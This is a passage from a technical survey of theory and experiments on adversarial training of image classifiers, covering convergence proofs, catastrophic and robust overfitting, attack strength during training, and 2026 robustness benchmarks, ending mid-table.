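In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of lazily trained networks is not robust, regardless of the training algorithm. They study ReLU networks of the form given at the start of this section, with standard Gaussian initial weights. Training may move each unit's weights by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, where $C_0$ is a constant.

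Before training, the network's output for an input of length 1 is typically about 0.7 in size, but its gradient with respect to the input has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$. For $d = 784$ that is about 20, so a perturbation of length 0.036 can typically flip the prediction. Training within the permitted region can change the output by at most $C_0$, and the gradient stays of order $\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt d$ along the gradient can still flip the prediction. With high probability over the starting weights, every network in the region has a robust error of at least 90%. The data may follow any distribution on the unit sphere, so this bound also applies to the robust error on a fixed training set.

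The theorem requires a network width between order $d^{2.4}$ and order $\exp(d^{0.24})$. With all constants set to 1, no width satisfies both bounds until $d$ reaches about 3 million, so the evidence for realistic dimensions is mainly experimental.

Wang and colleagues trained networks against PGD to separate handwritten 0s from 1s, projecting the weights back into the region after each step. With $m = 1{,}000$ units and $C_0 = 10$, robust accuracy collapsed once the perturbation exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$. With $d = 784$ pixels and a perturbation of 0.2, training reached full robustness against PGD only if each unit could move slightly more than $25/\sqrt m$. For 1,000 units this is 0.79, less than 3% of a unit's typical starting length of 28.

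This result does not contradict Gao and colleagues' convergence bound, which compares training with the best nearby network, because even that network may be poor. Their theorem for deep networks uses an ordinary random start, so its guarantee may have little value. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism.

The apparent conflict is over whether a robust network exists near initialization. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues' assumption that one does may be false, and that the differences between the two initialization schemes may not matter. But one of these differences removes the obstacle, which is a large random gradient at initialization. For one hidden layer, Gao and colleagues initialize units in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the outputs cancel and the initial network is zero everywhere, without that gradient.

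A simple calculation shows why this matters. Take a unit vector $u$ and move every hidden weight vector by $a_r c\,u/\sqrt m$. About half of the ReLU units are active on any input, so the output becomes

$$f(x) \;\approx\; \frac1m\sum_{r\,:\,\text{unit } r \text{ active}} c\,u^\top x \;\approx\; \frac c2\,u^\top x.$$

Each unit has moved at most $c/\sqrt m$, yet the network is now about as robust as the linear classifier $u$. If the units are not paired at initialization, the large random gradient remains after the same movement.

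Zhang and colleagues avoid the obstacle another way, by using small output weights so that the random starting function shrinks as the width grows. Their units may also move by order $m^{-1/6}$, rather than $m^{-1/2}$, on the scale that Wang and colleagues use. The conflict is therefore limited to networks with an unpaired start of ordinary size, movement of at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ per unit, and perturbations of at least order $1/\sqrt d$. Under the conditions of Wang and colleagues' theorem, these networks cannot reach a low robust loss.

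*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* proves that adversarial training of shallow networks, also with weights near their initial values, can reach the lowest possible robust test error for general data distributions. The proof assumes early stopping and an idealised attacker that always finds the worst perturbation. On data where a robust classifier exists, this result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' only if the trained networks lie outside the region Wang and colleagues study.

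### A proof for networks of any width

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) study a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. They assume that some linear classifier $v$ separates the classes with a margin $\gamma$ larger than $\varepsilon$, but they do not require a very wide network or a particular initialization.

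Their proof extends the perceptron argument for linear models. Suppose the output weights are $\pm1/\sqrt m$, and let $V$ be the reference network in which each hidden weight vector is $v/\sqrt m$, multiplied by the sign of the unit's output weight. Every attacked input still satisfies $y\,v^\top(x+\delta) \ge \gamma-\varepsilon$, and every unit has a slope of at least $\alpha$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore raises the inner product of the weights with $V$ by at least

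$$\eta\,|\ell'|\,\alpha\,(\gamma-\varepsilon),$$

where $|\ell'|$ is the slope of the logistic loss at the attacked score. Meanwhile, the length of the weights grows slowly, as in the perceptron proof. The loss need not be convex, because all units keep moving towards the same reference network. With an ordinary ReLU, $\alpha$ would be zero and the guaranteed progress would disappear.

In some round, the average $|\ell'|$ on new attacked data falls to $\tau$. Since $|\ell'|$ is at least $\tfrac12$ whenever the network is wrong, the network then misclassifies at most a fraction $2\tau$ of inputs under the training attack. For inputs of length at most 1, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and starting weights near zero, 40,000 steps are enough to bring this fraction down to 20%. If the attacker always finds the worst perturbation, the same bound applies to the true robust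 error.

Mianjy and Arora change the loss that the attacker maximises in order to show that PGD finds good enough perturbations. If $z$ is the signed score, they replace the usual logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, with $-\ln(1+e^{z})$. Both losses rise as the score falls, so the worst perturbation is the same. But at $z = 5$, a confident correct score, the absolute value of the slope is 0.007 for the usual loss and 0.993 for the new one. Plain gradient ascent is therefore much less likely to stall on inputs with such scores.

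However, their guarantee against all perturbations counts an error only if the attacker can push the normalised score below $-2\varepsilon(1-\alpha)$. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes this score by at most $\varepsilon$, so if the slope $\alpha$ is below $\tfrac12$, an input can count as an error only if the network misclassified it before the attack. The guarantee then does not establish any robustness on inputs that the network normally gets right. A corollary makes the threshold arbitrarily small, but only by shrinking all the scores in the same proportion. The problem disappears as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where the network becomes linear and the threshold becomes zero.

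### Feature purification

In the lazy regime, the hidden units hardly change, so training mostly reweights the random features the network started with. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose units learn new features, and explain how adversarial training changes those features.

Each input in their model is a combination of a few "words" from a dictionary, plus noise:

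$$x = \sum_{j=1}^d z_jM_j + \xi.$$

The words $M_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are non-zero, with $k$ smaller than $\sqrt d$, and many of these have size about $1/\sqrt k$. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w_j^*z_j$, where all the $w_j^*$ have similar sizes.

A linear classifier has to give weight to every word, so an attacker can spread a perturbation over all $d$ words and change the prediction with a total length of order $1/\sqrt d$. A ReLU network can resist larger perturbations by using thresholds. If each unit outputs zero until its word's coefficient exceeds about $1/(2\sqrt k)$, small changes to the coefficients of unused words have no effect. The attacker can then exploit only the $k$ or so active words, and needs a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt k$. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 28$, the two scales are 0.01 and 0.19.

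Ordinary training does not find the robust network. Many units each learn one dominant word but also accumulate small amounts of the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. Gradient descent adds this mixture because every word is slightly correlated with the label on average. A clean input contains few words and barely activates the mixture, so accuracy on clean data is nearly perfect. An attacker who moves the input along the mixture activates it in many units at once. At a perturbation radius slightly below $1/\sqrt k$, the robust error approaches 100% as $d$ grows, even with unlimited training data.

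Adversarial training starts from this network and removes most of the mixtures, while leaving the dominant words almost unchanged. In the proof, the attacker can use the fast gradient method, a one-step attack like FGSM that also works for other norms. The trained network still has nearly perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation of the same radius, whereas the lazy-regime bounds cover only the attack used in training. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or neural tangent kernel of this network can be robust at that radius on this data. A lazy network may therefore fit a finite training set robustly and still fail under attack on new inputs.

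They looked for the same pattern in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one test, a ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy before adversarial training, and over 65% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy afterwards. Most units' weights remained strongly correlated with their values before adversarial training, but had little in common with their random initial values. These results are consistent with purification but do not establish that removing dense mixtures caused the gain in robustness.

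### Robust features that start too slowly

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, start adversarial training from random weights and find a different mechanism. Their inputs consist of patches, like small regions of an image. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, and many others contain a weak, non-robust one. All the features are perpendicular to one another. The network applies the same units to every patch and adds up the results. Its activation function is a ReLU smoothed to be cubic near zero.

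Networks that use only the robust features and networks that use only the non-robust ones can both reach almost zero ordinary loss. Which kind training finds depends on which feature grows faster. Let $A$ and $B$ be a unit's weights on the robust and non-robust feature of its class, and let $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ be the strengths of these features in patch $p$. Early in ordinary training, the weights grow approximately as

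$$A \leftarrow A + cA^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3, \qquad B \leftarrow B + cB^2\sum_p\beta_p^3.$$

In Li and Li's simulation, each input has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The cubed strengths sum to 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the non-robust feature grows faster even though it is weaker in each patch. If the robust weight $A$ and the non-robust weight $B$ start at the same value and the steps are small, $B$ grows sharply when $A$ has only about doubled. The network then fits the data, the gradients shrink, and $A$ stops growing before it becomes useful.

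Adversarial training begins in a similar way, because the attacker's step is proportional to the gradient, which is small at first. Once $B$ is large, the step reaches its limit of $\varepsilon = 1.2$, and the attack changes the strength of a non-robust patch from 1 to $-0.2$. The smoothed ReLU outputs zero for negative values, so the unit receives no gradient from that patch and $B$ stops growing. The attack reduces the strength of the robust patch only from 2 to 0.8, so $A$ keeps growing at about 6% of its original rate, since $(0.8/2)^3 = 0.064$, and eventually exceeds $B$.

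The ReLU is an important difference from the linear SVM. In the SVM, an attack that reversed a non-robust feature led the trainer to reverse the feature's weight, which caused the cycle. In Li and Li's network, an attack that overshoots in the same way turns the unit off for that patch. Their trainer also takes small gradient steps instead of refitting completely, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ReLU.

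Li and Li prove that ordinary training on such data reaches almost perfect clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy on new inputs. Gradient adversarial training with their one-step attack reaches almost perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation within the radius. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise. Attacks such as FGSM use the full radius from the start, so the proof's analysis of the early phase does not directly apply to them.

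Li and Li also tracked robust and non-robust features on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Networks mainly learned the non-robust features under ordinary training, while adversarial training suppressed those features and strengthened the robust ones. The test is partly circular, because Li and Li constructed the robust images from the internal representations of an adversarially trained network.

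### Does ordinary training really miss robust networks?

Both feature-learning theories depend on carefully designed data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary training using very different data, a limited number of nearly perpendicular inputs of length $\sqrt d$. The result holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, whenever continuous-time gradient descent brings the loss to zero.

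Two networks can fit the same training data exactly but differ greatly in how large a perturbation it takes to change their predictions. In one example, the data are $d$ perpendicular inputs, half from each class, and each network has one hidden unit per input $x_j$. The first network uses hidden weights $2x_j/d$ and a threshold of 1, and the second uses weights $x_j/d$ and no threshold. Both give every training input the correct output of $1$ or $-1$. In the first network, each input is far from activating the other inputs' units, and changing a prediction takes a perturbation of length at least $\sqrt d/2$. In the second, each input is exactly on the edge of activating all the other units, and a perturbation of length $2\sqrt2$ is enough. For $d = 10{,}000$, these lengths are 50 and about 2.8.

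Gradient descent favours small weights relative to the output, and the second network has smaller weights. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, every network that training can converge to in direction has this kind of weakness. As in feature purification, robustness requires thresholds that ordinary training does not encourage. The theorem limits the number of training inputs that attain the margin, and it does not show that adversarial training would find the robust network.

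Even when ordinary training does converge to a robust network, it can take impractically long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study two ReLU units and two training inputs, $-1$ and $1$, with opposite labels:

$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1x+b_1) - \max(0, w_2x+b_2).$$

The most robust boundary is at $x = 0$. Once each unit responds to only one of the inputs, the boundary lies at

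$$x^* = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant determined by the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like $\ln t$. The boundary therefore approaches zero at a rate of $1/\ln t$ for almost all starting weights that classify both inputs correctly with a low enough loss.

Suppose training starts with $w_1 = 2.8$, $w_2 = -0.2$ and no offsets. The boundary starts at zero, moves away, and then slowly returns. The numerator approaches 1.3, so the boundary comes within 0.01 of zero only when the denominator reaches about 130, which takes roughly $10^{56}$ steps. The theorem concerns gradient descent without an attacker. For linear models under $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarial training with a fixed radius improved the corresponding rate only by a constant factor, but Smorodinsky and colleagues do not show whether the same is true here.

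### Assumptions that practice does not meet

| Proof | Network | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Very wide, any depth, near its start | Unit-length inputs | Loss under the training attack close to the best nearby robust loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | Very wide, one hidden layer, near its start | Well-separated, unit-length inputs | Low training loss under the training attack |
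| Mianjy and Arora | One hidden layer, leaky ReLU, any width | Linearly separable with margin above $\varepsilon$ | Few errors on new data under the training attack; weaker bound for all attacks |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | One hidden layer, starting from ordinary training | Sparse combinations of perpendicular words | Low robust error on new data against all attacks |
| Li and Li | One hidden layer, smoothed ReLU, random start | Patches with perpendicular features | Low robust error on new data against all attacks |

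Practical image classifiers have many layers, all of them trained. Of these proofs, only the one by Gao and colleagues covers deep networks, and it keeps the first and last layers fixed. The width it requires increases with depth, so it cannot explain why a deeper network might be more robust. For comparison with that width, the widest layers of a standard ResNet-18 have 512 channels.

The strongest guarantees require the most specific assumptions about the data. When features are perpendicular, a proof can track each one separately, but features in real images overlap and depend on one another. Allen-Zhu and Li also raise the units' thresholds by hand during ordinary training, although they argue that trainable thresholds would grow on their own if the noise is large enough. Li and Li list deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as open problems.

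More recent work keeps many of these simplifications. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) study a student network that learns from a robust teacher's predicted probabilities on attacked inputs. They prove that a confident teacher can make the student memorise noise if the student cannot represent some of the teacher's robust features. Their student has one hidden layer, and during training the attacker may change only the patch that contains the useful signal.

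The lazy-regime theorems and Mianjy and Arora's theorem guarantee that at least one round of training produces a good network, but not necessarily the last round. Finding that network would require saving the weights from each round and comparing their attacked losses. None of the five proofs in the table shows that the weights converge or that training reaches a Nash equilibrium.

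## Do stronger attacks during training make deep networks more robust?

The convergence proofs for very wide networks bound the loss under whatever attack is used in training, so the guarantee is weak if that attack is weak. In experiments, stronger training attacks improve robustness up to a point. Training on one-step attacks can leave a deep network with no robustness, especially at a large perturbation radius, but going from ten steps to forty adds almost nothing. Using weaker attacks early in training can help, but mostly with accuracy on clean images, and the gain in robustness shrinks as the test attack gets stronger.

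### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. After ordinary training, it misclassified 89.4% of images attacked with FGSM. Training with equal weight on clean and freshly attacked images reduced this error to 17.9%. Training on images with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by 0.25 only reduced it to 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size.

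They measured robustness with the same one-step attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues tested with PGD and found that networks trained on FGSM attacks with a large radius were not robust to it. They attribute this to FGSM producing such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them. With a small radius, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so one-step training works.

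Training with PGD gave robustness to both kinds of attack:

| Test attack | MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| strongest PGD tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

A short attack is good enough for training only if a longer search would not find perturbations with much higher loss. The main evidence that it would not is the experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, in which the final losses were close together. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies only on gradients.

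Near the decision boundary, even small differences in loss between runs can determine whether an attack succeeds. On MNIST, a 40-step attack reduced accuracy to 93.2% with one starting point and 90.4% with twenty, because an attack with restarts succeeds if any of its runs does.

### How one-step training collapses

One-step training often works for a while before it fails. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Around epoch 23, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero against PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% against FGSM. Networks trained this way classify about 85% of clean images correctly, so FGSM was no longer lowering the network's accuracy.

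Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Accuracy against PGD drops to zero on the training images as well as on new ones, so poor generalisation alone can't explain it.

FGSM always finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear over the whole permitted region, but it can miss it otherwise. For example, suppose the loss on one input is $1.1 + \sin(\pi\delta)$, with $\varepsilon = 1$. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is positive, so FGSM moves to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is 1.1, the same as without an attack. The worst perturbation is $\delta = 0.5$, where the loss is 2.1, and training at $\delta = 1$ may not lower the loss there. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, FGSM would find the worst perturbation.

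Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear by its gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(w, x, y),\; \nabla_x \ell(w, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random point in the permitted region. The alignment is 1 for a linear loss and 0 in the sine example with $\varepsilon = 1$. In the ResNet-18 it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch, at the same time as the robustness disappeared. Before that, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss.

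The collapse also happened in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained with $\varepsilon = 10/255$. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the problem to particular filters.

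Training starts well because randomly initialised networks are nearly linear at this scale. The ResNet-18 began with an alignment of 0.85, and very wide one-layer convolutional networks provably have an alignment of at least 0.5 at initialisation.

Catastrophic overfitting can look like successful convergence. When the four-filter network collapsed, its loss under PGD grew about tenfold, but its loss under FGSM, which training was minimising, went down. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend running a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images after each epoch, and stopping training if accuracy suddenly drops.

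### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues prevented the collapse at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ by starting FGSM from a random point in the permitted region and taking a step of $10/255$. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts rose from zero to 46.1%.

They describe this as equally effective as PGD training, but in their own results, training the same kind of network with seven PGD steps did better, reaching 50.7%, although it took 69 minutes instead of 12. Their claim fits better with the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues, which comes from a different network and a weaker test.

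The two methods were closer on MNIST, with accuracies of 88.8% and 89.9% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1 with an integer-programming solver. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Because these values are exact, testing with a stronger attack could not change the comparison.

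Wong and colleagues suggest that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, and a network might learn to resist only such perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to move every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$. Training still produced 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for unrestricted PGD, so variety is not necessary.

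They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a shorter perturbation stays closer to where the linear approximation holds. With $d$ pixel values and a step of size $\alpha$ no larger than $2\varepsilon$, the average Euclidean length is at most

$$\sqrt d\;\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and a step of $10/255$, the formula gives about the length of a plain FGSM perturbation of size $7/255$. Plain FGSM with that smaller step did about as well (45.4%) as FGSM with a random start (45.6%) when both runs were stopped before any collapse. The formula also explains why training collapsed to zero when Wong and colleagues used a step of $2\varepsilon$, despite the random start. A step that large always ends at a corner of the permitted region, so the perturbation has its full length.

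*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that one-step training succeeds when it can recover from a collapse. In one experiment, training used FGSM without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. This is consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that randomness is not essential, but the two papers disagree about what one-step training needs to succeed.

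A random start only postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest workable radius from $6/255$ to $9/255$, but robust accuracy was zero at $10/255$.

### How many steps are enough?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also developed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every radius they tried, up to $32/255$, but made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, testing each network with PGD at the radius used in training:

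| Training attack | $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | $\varepsilon = 16/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One step, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Two steps with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Ten steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At radii up to about $6/255$, all the methods did almost equally well. At $16/255$, even two-step training was unreliable, since the 9.9% average over five runs had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Ten-step training did best at both $8/255$ and $16/255$, but it beat one-step training with GradAlign, which prevented the collapse, by only 2.5 and 4.4 points respectively.

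The ranking of the one-step methods also holds under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. At $8/255$, it lowered GradAlign's accuracy to 44.5% and the random start's to 42.8%, so GradAlign's advantage fell from 2.5 to 1.7 points.

The ImageNet results do not fit this pattern neatly. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at $2/255$, $4/255$ or $6/255$. At $6/255$, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs and ended with 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still describes the mechanism behind catastrophic overfitting as inadequately explained.

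Increasing the number of attack steps beyond ten adds almost no robustness. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with between 10 and 40 steps of size $\varepsilon/6$ and found very similar robustness. The size of the steps made more difference than their number. Twelve steps of size $\varepsilon/6$ in the same direction are enough to cross the entire permitted region.

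### Weaker attacks early in training

Wang and colleagues then studied when during training a strong attack is useful. They judge an attack by how much the loss could still rise if it were linear from the current point onwards. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the attacked input $x+\delta$, this amount is

$$c(\delta) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta^\top g.$$

In the sine example with $\varepsilon = 1$, $c$ is zero at the worst perturbation, $\delta = 0.5$, and about 6.3 at the point FGSM returns. But a value of zero does not prove that the attack is strong, because $c$ is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, as it was for the single ReLU unit on which PGD could not move from a negative starting point.

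On CIFAR-10, PGD reached low values of $c$ much more easily at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust.

It is unclear whether this swap helped because FGSM is weaker. Early in training the loss is nearly linear, and in the ResNet-18 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, FGSM reached almost the same loss as PGD until the collapse. Wang and colleagues used a smaller, eight-layer network, so the difference between the attacks may have been larger.

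Their full method weakens the early attacks more directly. It stops PGD on each image as soon as $c$ falls below a threshold, and it lowers the threshold steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. They also prove a convergence bound. As training gets longer, the average squared gradient of the robust loss falls to at most

$$\frac{2B^2c}{\mu},$$

where $c$ is now the largest value left by any attack, $B$ limits how fast the gradient in the weights changes with the input, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards in the perturbation. This gives a reason to want accurate attacks late in training, but it does not imply that accurate attacks are harmful early. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which is false even for a linear classifier with the logistic loss.

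In the eight-layer network, the gain from this schedule depended on the test:

| Test attack on CIFAR-10 | PGD throughout | Gradually stronger attacks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.31% | 72.17% | 5.86 |
| FGSM | 48.65% | 52.81% | 4.16 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 44.39% | 48.06% | 3.67 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40.02% | 42.40% | 2.38 |
| C&W, 30 steps | 36.33% | 37.26% | 0.93 |

The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack replaces the usual loss with one based on the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. It was the strongest attack in this comparison, and the gain measured with it was less than a quarter of the gain measured with FGSM.

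Curriculum adversarial training, a simpler schedule that Cai and colleagues introduced in 2018, increases the number of PGD steps during training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised clean accuracy to 72.4%, but its accuracy against the C&W attack was 35.8%, slightly below that of ordinary PGD training.

### Friendly adversarial training

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) weakens the attack according to the model's prediction. Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has misclassified the image. The image counts as only one error in robust accuracy however high its loss becomes, but the extra steps can push it deep into the region of another class, where it is hard for the network to fit along with the clean images.

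Friendly adversarial training aims for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that make the network misclassify the input by some margin. In practice, the trainer runs PGD and stops a fixed number of steps, $\tau$, after the first misclassification, or uses the full attack if PGD never causes one. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to cause a misclassification, so the attacks grow stronger without a schedule.

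On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose with $\tau$ up to about two extra steps and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, the equilibrium attack is also weaker than the greedy one, but unlike stopping PGD early, it accounts for how the trainer will respond.

The next table compares these methods on large networks called Wide ResNets, each tested at $8/255$. All PGD results come from Mądry and colleagues.

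| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Increasing number of steps (Cai and colleagues) | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Gradually stronger attacks (Wang and colleagues) | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, trained at $8/255$ (Zhang and colleagues) | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, trained at $16/255$ (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

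At the usual training radius, friendly training improved clean accuracy by two points and left robustness about the same. Robust accuracy rose only when Zhang and colleagues doubled the radius, which lets the attack reach farther even though it stops early. The larger radius is therefore part of the reason for the gain.

They also applied the idea to TRADES, a method that trains on clean images and penalises differences between predictions on the clean and attacked versions. With the larger radius, accuracy against 20-step PGD rose from 56.6% to 57.1%, but accuracy under C&W was 54.4%, compared with 54.5% for ordinary TRADES. With the usual radius, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.6%, and accuracy under C&W barely changed.

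Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that some of the loss in accuracy on clean images is avoidable, but not their stronger conclusion that robustness need not compromise that accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with a Wide ResNet and ordinary training, about six points more than the best result for friendly adversarial training in the table.

### How reliable are these gains?

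Gains of two to four points are small compared with the effect of other training choices. Wong and colleagues reached 50.7% with PGD training, using a much smaller network and a harder test than any result in the table's PGD column. They changed the learning-rate schedule and trained for only 40 epochs, though clean accuracy was lower, at 82.5%. Part of the apparent advantage of weaker attacks may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline. The comparison on the eight-layer network is fairer in this respect, because Wang and colleagues trained all the models themselves.

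Neither the scheduled attacks nor friendly training was tested against AutoAttack in these comparisons. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that Croce and Hein used AutoAttack in 2020 to re-test most recently published defences and found that many supposed improvements over PGD training came from overestimated robustness. Only methods that used extra unlabelled data did better than standard PGD training. The gains of Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues may still be real, but they shrank under C&W, which is a reason to expect even smaller gains under AutoAttack.

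The evidence against weak attacks is much stronger than the evidence for using weaker attacks early in training. A fall from 40% to zero is far too large for tuning or the choice of test attack to explain. The evidence for weaker early attacks is a difference of a few percentage points, and these methods still use strong attacks in the final stage of training on any image for which the network has learned to resist attacks.

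### Robust accuracy in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the best of 98 models reached 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, and the average robust accuracy was 53.4%. On ImageNet, with a smaller radius of $4/255$, the average robust accuracy of 30 models was 46.7%. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the leading result was not recent.

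Robust models are still less accurate on clean data. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and found that clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Stronger training attacks account for little of the progress since 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) trained a network that reached 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. Their training attack used ten PGD steps of size $2/255$. Mądry and colleagues had trained with seven steps of the same size and reached 46% on an easier test.

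The main differences were in the data and the model. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They also used the TRADES loss, averaged the weights during training and replaced the ReLU with a smoother function, so one cannot attribute the whole 28-point difference to data and size.

Their scaling experiments separate some of these causes. They kept the attack fixed and varied the number of parameters $N$ from 6 million to 316 million, the number of synthetic images $D$ from 5 million to 100 million, and the quality of the images. A formula of the form

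$$\frac{a}{N^p} + \frac{b}{D^q} + e$$

described the resulting loss on attacked and clean test images, with $b$ and $e$ depending on image quality. Larger networks and more or better images all lowered the loss. The formula has no term for attack strength, because Bartoldson and colleagues did not vary it. Their results show that robustness can improve a great deal without a stronger attack, but not how much a stronger attack would add at this scale.

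Extra attack steps also use computing power that could go toward more data or a larger model. With ten-step training, each update already takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack on the best network had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. If this also happens during training, finding the worst perturbation can mean training the network on a wrong label.

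## Does training a deep network for longer make it more robust?

Training a deep network adversarially for longer can make it less robust on new data, whereas long ordinary training rarely harms accuracy on new data, even after the network has fitted every training example. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

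This is robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, which destroys robustness on the training images too. Rice and colleagues found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Attack | Best robust accuracy | At the end | Loss in points |
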